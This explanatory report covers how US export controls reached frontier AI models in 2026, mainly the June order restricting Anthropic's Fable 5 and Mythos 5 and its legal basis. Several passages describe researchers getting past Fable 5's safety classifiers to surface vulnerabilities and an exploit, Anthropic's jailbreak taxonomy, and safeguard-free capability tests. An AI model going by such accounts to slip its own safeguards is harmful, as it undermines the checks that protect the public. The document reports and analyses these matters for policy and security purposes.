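# Export controls and national-security review of frontier AI model releases

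## How export controls work and what a capability threshold is

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before listed goods, software or know-how go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments have long used them for weapons and for items with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, pathogens and computer chips. In 2026 they began to use them for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the step as unprecedented. President Trump had set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models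 ten days before the order, and in October China proposed an export list with thresholds for AI models.

Officials worry mainly about what frontier AI models can do in hacking and biology, and about agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The export control law they are trying to use long predates these concerns. Most of the legal problems arise because it was written for physical goods, blueprints and computer files.

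### What the US rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US export rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* separates three kinds of item. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software and technology. Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology is "information necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it. This information can take any form, including a blueprint or a conversation. BIS's examples of possible forms include "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, so it is no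 evidence that anyone meant AI. The words "of an item" are more important, because they mean that technology is always information for making or using something else. For example, a drawing of a turbine blade is information for making the blade.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, so an upload counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. This is called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of a program that programmers write, but not object code, the form that a machine runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released by letting a foreign person hear it, read it, or inspect an object that reveals it. Anyone who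 causes a release by handing over a password needs the same permission as someone who sends the file.

The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipment from one foreign country to another, as well as release to a national of a third country. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change in end use or end user within one foreign country, such as when a German firm sells an American machine to another firm in Germany.

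All this applies only to information that is not yet public. Under the published exclusion, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule. Posting it on a public website is enough, as is placing it in an open library or distributing it without limits at a conference. A manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers also qualifies if the writer intends it for publication. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, as do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. So BIS has narrowed the exclusion for particular kinds of file before, but it has written no exception for AI models.

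### Control lists, end uses and letters

Most exporters deal with the EAR through the Commerce Control List. The list has ten subject categories, each divided into the same five groups, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that shows its category and group. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. (BIS created that entry in January 2025 for certain AI models and removed it in November 2026.) An exporter finds the item's ECCN, looks up the reasons for control, and checks them against a chart of destination countries. If the chart shows that the item needs a licence, an exception may still remove the requirement. Items under the EAR without their own entry go into a residual class called EAR99, which BIS describes as including many widely traded consumer and industrial goods. Most of these need no licence for most destinations.

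End-use controls, by contrast, depend on who receives an item or what it will be used for. BIS warns exporters that they may need a licence on these grounds even when the list and the destination require none. For example, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same chips can go to the same data centre without this licence if its customers are headquartered elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes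 awareness of a high probability, so an exporter gains nothing by not asking who the customers are.

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for stated exports. The duty begins with the letter, so the company can't look it up in advance as it could with a list or a published end-use rule. Several end-use provisions give BIS this power. One of them, as Mayer Brown explains, lets BIS act when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The item need not be on the control list. BIS (2008) also made clear that a letter can stop a shipment already on its way. Letters let the government act quickly when it has just learned of a danger, but other companies don't know whether the same reasoning applies to their own products.

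### One model in four situations

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Today's General Counsel's *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights*, which reports an analysis by lawyers at Sidley, says that a model's output is meaningless without the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

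Developers let people use a model in two main ways. With API access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet. The provider can refuse requests or close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked what the export is when the product is a service that people can reach from anywhere: the weights, running the model, or the capability itself.

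Suppose an American company has trained a model and keeps the weights private. Before June 2026, the answer to Hoefer's question would have depended on what the company did next.

**The company sends the weights to its London office.** This is an export because the file leaves the United States, even if the recipient works for the sender. BIS controls exports of both software and technology, so it doesn't matter which of the two the weights are. Whether the company needed a licence is a separate question. The only list entry written for weights, 4E091, was created by a rule that BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In practice, the company could have sent the file unless it knew of a forbidden end use or end user, though Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. Sending the weights on from London to Paris would be a reexport, and giving them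 to another British firm would be an in-country transfer.

If a company shares a model's weights with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, whether it has made a deemed export depends on how the weights are classified. If they are technology, the company has made a deemed export to Canada, and it needs a licence if sending the same technology there would require one. If they are software, sharing them is a deemed export only if they are source code. Weights do not look like source code, which is a human-written expression of a process, but they are not quite object code either, because a separate program has to read them before anything runs.

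The best evidence for that reading is that BIS had put 4E091 in the group for technology, but the definition of technology fits a model poorly. Technology has to be information for developing, producing or using some item, and it is not obvious which item that is when the information is the model itself. Mayer Brown raises the same objection to the Commerce Department's June letter, which did not identify any item that the Claude models were needed to develop, produce or use. The doubt would rarely have mattered in practice for a Canadian, but it could have mattered a great deal for an engineer whose latest citizenship was Chinese.

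A query sent by API from a customer in Paris would not ordinarily have counted as an export of the model. BIS addressed similar questions in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown reports that companies relied on them widely. BIS (2009) found that selling computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. However, Americans who know that their service will directly help someone to make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries, need a licence even if no controlled item changes hands. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to people who use a finished application on an American server without downloading it.

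These opinions are less reliable for AI than they may appear. In the 2014 letter, BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not elaborate. The storefront's users sent in their own data and got it back processed, but a language model can produce information that the user never had. If an answer contained unpublished instructions for making a listed item, the answer might be an export of technology. BIS also warned in its 2009 opinion, which dealt with rented computers, that its conclusions could change with the facts.

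Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. ECRA does not explicitly address such access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's announcement of the Senate version. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks the power today. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have. The November chip rule fits the narrower view of BIS's powers because it reaches cloud customers indirectly, through a licence for the chips.

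**The company posts the weights for anyone to download.** The exclusion for published material covers both software and technology, so the weights ordinarily fall outside the EAR whichever they are. Models whose terms of use forbid redistribution are doubtful cases, because the exclusion requires that there be no such restriction. From a security standpoint alone, the result is odd, because the company might need permission to give the weights to one colleague abroad but not to release them to everyone.

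### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

None of those four answers depends on how dangerous the model is. A government that wants to restrict only the most capable models also needs a way to identify them, and there are two main methods.

A compute threshold is a stated amount of calculation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

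training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 300 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the Act, regulators presume a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The example model's total is below the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report.

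Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for what a government cares about, and an increasingly poor one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold that at first covers only the largest model soon covers models well behind the frontier. The paper also points out that regulators rely on figures reported by the companies themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them.

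Capable models can also stay below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways this can happen, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more computing power when the model runs. It still defends compute thresholds as a first screen, which seems about right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that early rules focused on pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training, but that the reinforcement learning that follows it and computation at the time of use have become relatively more important.

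A capability threshold is a stated level of what a model can do, at which extra duties or restrictions begin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets such thresholds for their own models. A capability threshold tracks the actual danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but somebody has to test the model, because neither the amount of compute used to train it nor its weights show directly whether it can break into a network.

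The result depends on how the testers set up the test and where they draw the line. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test frontier models. The testers gave models a simulated company network to take over, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An open-weight Chinese model completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A threshold of one success would cover all of these models, but a threshold of success in most attempts would cover only the closed ones. The testers had also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. That is sensible if the concern is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's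 safeguards, but the results are less informative about what an ordinary customer could do.

Hoefer distinguishes a test of capability from a test of incremental risk. Under the first, a model that can write working attack code exceeds the threshold, whatever else is on the market. The second measures how much the model adds to what an adversary can already get, which researchers call uplift. The second test avoids restricting one company's product when an equally capable model is free to download, but it requires officials to know what every rival model in the world can do. The capability test is much easier to run, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it. It could also end up covering nearly every frontier model. He still has some sympathy with it, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. CAISI was already testing unreleased models when he wrote in June 2026, but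 he found no published standard connecting a test result with a particular restriction.

### Five questions for each case

The measures that governments have taken or proposed differ on a handful of points, and five questions bring them out.

- **What triggers the rule?** It may be an amount of compute, a test result, a customer's identity, or an official's judgement about one product.
- **What does it control?** A rule on weights leaves API access alone, and a rule on access may do nothing about a file that is already public.
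- **Who decides?** A company can calculate its own training compute. If the test is classified, it has to take the government's word for the result.
- **Whom does it cut off?** A rule aimed at one country's intelligence services can also stop allied customers and the developer's own foreign staff.
- **How can anyone challenge it?** BIS is taking public comments on its November chip rule for 60 days. An is-informed letter comes with no such period, which leaves its recipient to negotiate with the department or go to court.

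## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first US export controls on access to an AI model lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them on Anthropic's two newest Claude models in an is-informed letter to the company on June 12, 2026, and withdrew them on June 30. During that time, both models went offline worldwide, members of Congress questioned the order's legal basis, and an Anthropic customer sued the government.

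### Two products built on one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public and had tight limits on cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. It is a different model from Claude Mythos Preview, which selected organisations had been using since April. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

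Fable 5's limits depend heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking work. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing it would frustrate users. The margin makes many jailbreaks less useful, because a prompt that gets past the classifiers may yield only an answer that would have done little harm anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them.

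According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat these safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and it planned to catch attackers through monitoring. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

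### The letter of June 12

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the two models could be jailbroken, as Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because officials feared attacks on the financial system, according to Fortune (2026).

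Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It required a licence before the company exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own employees.

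Anthropic described the order as covering every foreign national, but the legal term, "foreign person", is narrower. Under the EAR it excludes lawful permanent residents, so a German engineer could have kept using the models with a green card but not on a work visa. The distinction made no difference to customers because Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

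The is-informed letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic restricted every foreign customer in every country, unlike its earlier ones. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

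Lutnick cited concern about military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter. But Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the danger, so the public debate relied on what officials told reporters and what Anthropic chose to publish.

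### Two accounts of the trigger

The two sides agree that Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. They disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic behaved when officials raised it.

Much of the administration's case concerned Anthropic's behaviour. An official said that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to Fortune's (2026) summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", as Lawrence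 reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Others told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the president's executive order of June 2 on reviewing frontier models, although that review is voluntary.

Two other explanations don't depend on how Anthropic behaved toward the government. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the real reason, no change to Anthropic's safeguards would have been enough, and the same reasoning would apply to any rival model of similar ability. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Such a fear would fit the legal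 ground about foreign military intelligence better than the Amazon report does, but the evidence for it is thin.

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had got nothing special out of Fable 5. It tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked routine defensive work.

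Anthropic had a stake in these tests, but outside opinion mostly supports the company. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. At least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work told the press that it was defensive research and not a "jailbreak". Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the fix.

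The tests show that the answers Amazon obtained were ordinary, but not how far a patient attacker could have pushed the same technique. It would have been reasonable for the government to worry about that for a few days while it checked. Sacks's main complaint is that Amodei refused a request to withdraw the model, and Anthropic doesn't say in its June 30 account whether he did. Anthropic has much the better evidence on the technical question, but there is little evidence about its conduct except the word of officials who were angry with it.

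The two sides also applied different tests. In Hoefer's terms, Anthropic argued that Fable 5 gave attackers little uplift, which would not satisfy an official who cares only about capability. The argument for acting early, that a capability can't be taken back, is weaker for a model behind an API than for one whose weights are public. Anthropic could close an account or change a classifier at any time, though it could not take back what users had already extracted.

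Political hostility made the government's motives harder to judge. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was challenging the designation in court. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute.

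On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested all models against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

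### How the restrictions ended

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. In a second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original order.

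Releasing Mythos 5, the more dangerous product, before Fable 5 makes sense if the concern is who the users are. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, while Fable 5 was open to the public. Releasing a model only to vetted users is called trusted access.

The exemption is harder to explain as it applies to Anthropic's staff. Lutnick let the company's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention them when discussing Fable 5. Read literally, the exemption let a Canadian engineer at Anthropic work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with added safeguards. This may have been an oversight by officials writing the rules in haste.

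On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. His third letter, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, recorded three commitments by the company, which Spencer Fane lists as looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

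The technical fix was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so it is impossible to judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. In Anthropic's own tests, Haiku 4.5 could also do what the classifier is meant to stop Fable 5 from doing.

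Anthropic also wants companies and governments to agree on how to rate a jailbreak. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it began drafting a scale, which Spencer Fane compares to the system that security researchers use to score software flaws. The draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
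- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on capability gain. The proposal therefore incorporates Anthropic's side of the June argument, since an official who cares about capability regardless of what else is available would reject that criterion. Still, the other three criteria would have given the two sides something concrete to discuss on June 11. The bigger omission is a score at which a company should withdraw a model. Anthropic promised immediate countermeasures for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks. But officials and the company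 could agree on a score and still disagree about what to do.

### Did the law allow it?

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter on June 16. The letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and Mayer Brown names the same two. Neither analysis lists 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, among the grounds, although some blog posts said the letter relied on it.

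#### Emerging technologies

The first provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls. The government's case on this point has strengths. The provision expressly mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress plainly expected Commerce to use letters. Frontier AI is an emerging technology in any ordinary sense, and BIS included AI among the candidate categories when it invited public comment in 2018.

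However, the power applies only to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process for these models and, if not, on what basis it could skip it. The present text puts interim controls after identification, so it does not fit well with the argument that such controls would be useless if they had to wait for months of comment. The government could make that argument, and it is a good reason for Congress to change the law. A general consultation on AI in 2018 is a weak substitute for a decision about large language models in 2026.

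#### Military intelligence

The second provision, § 744.22(b) of the EAR (in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations), covers diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can apply it to specific exports without any public process. Mayer Brown accepts that the two models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

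The government's best argument for basing a worldwide licence requirement on a rule about a few countries is that diversion often runs through third countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, and Anthropic had just admitted that it couldn't tell its users' nationalities. A requirement limited to China would have been easy to evade.

That argument justifies broad controls, but probably not controls this broad. The rule refers to specific exports, but the letter covered all exports of the models, including access for allied governments and Anthropic's own researchers. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. After two weeks, he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions, which suggests that the staff were never much of a diversion risk. Mayer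 Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

#### Is a model "technology"?

Whether a model counts as technology under the EAR matters more for some parts of the order than for others. The military-intelligence rule covers any item under the EAR, so the government could treat the weights as software and still require a licence to send them abroad. The emerging-technology provision applies only to technology. A deemed export to someone inside the United States must also involve technology, unless the government can show that the weights are source code.

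Rozenshtein suggests that the government could avoid this problem by arguing that a model's answers can themselves be technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using something the EAR control, such as tools for cyberattacks. This is the government's most promising theory because it matches what officials feared. There is also no doubt that users receive the answers a model sends them.

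The order, however, restricted the models rather than a category of answers, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein says that Commerce would therefore have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends again on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

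#### Is API access an export?

The order is weakest in treating remote access as an export. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, only access to the capability crosses the border, as Reddie argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The order also departed from BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud services, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In the 2011 opinion, BIS told a provider that the provider would not make a deemed export if its foreign network administrators handled customers' data. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that existing law does not cover remote access.

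BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that if access isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign persons inside the United States from using the models.

The government's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then selling access gradually transfers the model in effect. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the answers to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it.

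The analogy is good but imperfect, because in distillation the provider sends out the material that the copier needs. The argument still supports limits on bulk querying, but not on ordinary use abroad, such as a dentist in Lyon asking Fable 5 to draft a letter.

BIS left itself some flexibility in its 2014 opinion, and an agency may revise such opinions. But one would expect it to explain such a large change, and Lutnick's letter gave no explanation.

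The exclusion for published material seems to help Anthropic less, although Harvard Law Review offers it as a plausible way out. Anthropic had made a service available to the public but kept the weights secret.

The weights are the easiest thing to bring under the rules, as Rozenshtein says, but a control on them alone would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have blocked Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

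### What a court could do

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", which may be nearly enough for an order to stand under ECRA. The act exempts actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Someone challenging an export control order therefore generally cannot ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or poorly explained, as they could in most areas of federal regulation.

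A plaintiff can still argue only that the order violates the Constitution or that the official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted. Courts rarely accept the second argument. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on a list of restricted foreign firms. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and mandatory prohibition, which it could not do. By that standard, a plaintiff would have to show that the law plainly forbids the government from treating API access as an export, not just that this reading is probably wrong.

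Anthropic never tested this because it chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued instead. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, that Commerce could not treat access to a model as a release, and that the model's outputs are informational material, which a separate sanctions law protects.

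The outcome of the case is unclear. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot. Legion could answer that he had expressly reserved the power to reimpose them, and courts sometimes continue with a case when the defendant is free to resume the challenged conduct. Without a ruling, whether API access is an export remains as unresolved as it was on June 12, although Commerce has now acted once as if it is.

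### Foreign staff and allied countries

After the order ended, multinational companies still faced the risk that Commerce would issue another like it. Employees in an American office might then be able to use a model that colleagues in Toronto, or visa holders in the same office, could not. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, Anthropic could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. Americans would keep access, but this would also remove one of the main pressures on the government to settle quickly.

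European politicians reacted angrily. Despite their political differences, Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands all joined calls for Europe to develop its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Europe did depend on American AI. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to the earlier Mythos Preview so that they could look for vulnerabilities, as Al Jazeera reported in *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Allies that defended their networks with an American model now had to consider that they could suddenly lose access to the next one.

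Christakis (2026, *The Anthropic episode*) objected to describing the order as a kill switch aimed at Europe. He thought it might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate reaction, but not a deliberate move against allies. The record supports him on intent, since Americans also lost access and officials' complaints were about Anthropic. But losing a model causes the same problems for a foreign bank or hospital regardless of what the US government intended.

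The episode also undercut the administration's effort to make US technology the world standard by promoting exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind its export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". That may be too strong, given how quickly the order ended. Kerry (2026) argues more mildly in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that foreign buyers already frustrated with the United States will want a more coherent and transparent policy before they commit.

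Buyers who look elsewhere can turn to Chinese models. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that these will remain behind Mythos 5 in the near term, but cites reports that they can do most of what Fable 5 does. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues that strict controls encourage customers to buy inferior substitutes and other countries to improve them. He saw this happen with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He doesn't think loose controls work either, because some of the technology will inevitably reach China and Russia. He also doubts that technical patches like Anthropic's will be a permanent fix. He would prefer the United States to innovate faster, which is sensible but doesn't help an official decide how to respond to a jailbreak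 report.

Many allies still lacked access to Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic first restored access only to a set of US organisations, and said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on adding other American and international partners. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give allies access, but the government was influencing who could use the model through its working relationship with the company.

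## The voluntary federal review of frontier models and GPT-5.6

Officials first took a close interest in who could use Anthropic's strongest models in April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

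Giving defenders the model early helps if they can patch their systems before someone else builds an equally good model, because a patched flaw is much less useful to an attacker. It helps less for a hospital or water company that isn't on the early-access list.

Mythos's reputation may exceed its abilities. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert Alex Stamos called it probably the best model for finding bugs, but much better than its rivals on only some tests. Its skill at writing working exploits stood out to him. He thought Anthropic was partly responsible for its own troubles because it had played up the model. Mythos still changed policy in Washington. Trump had taken office promising to free AI from government constraints, but by early May his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models,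 according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### What Trump ordered

In late May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an executive order on the subject after it had already invited AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Officials had spent weeks fighting over how restrictive and how compulsory the testing of new models should be. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

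*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes from the draft. Trump cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14. He also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

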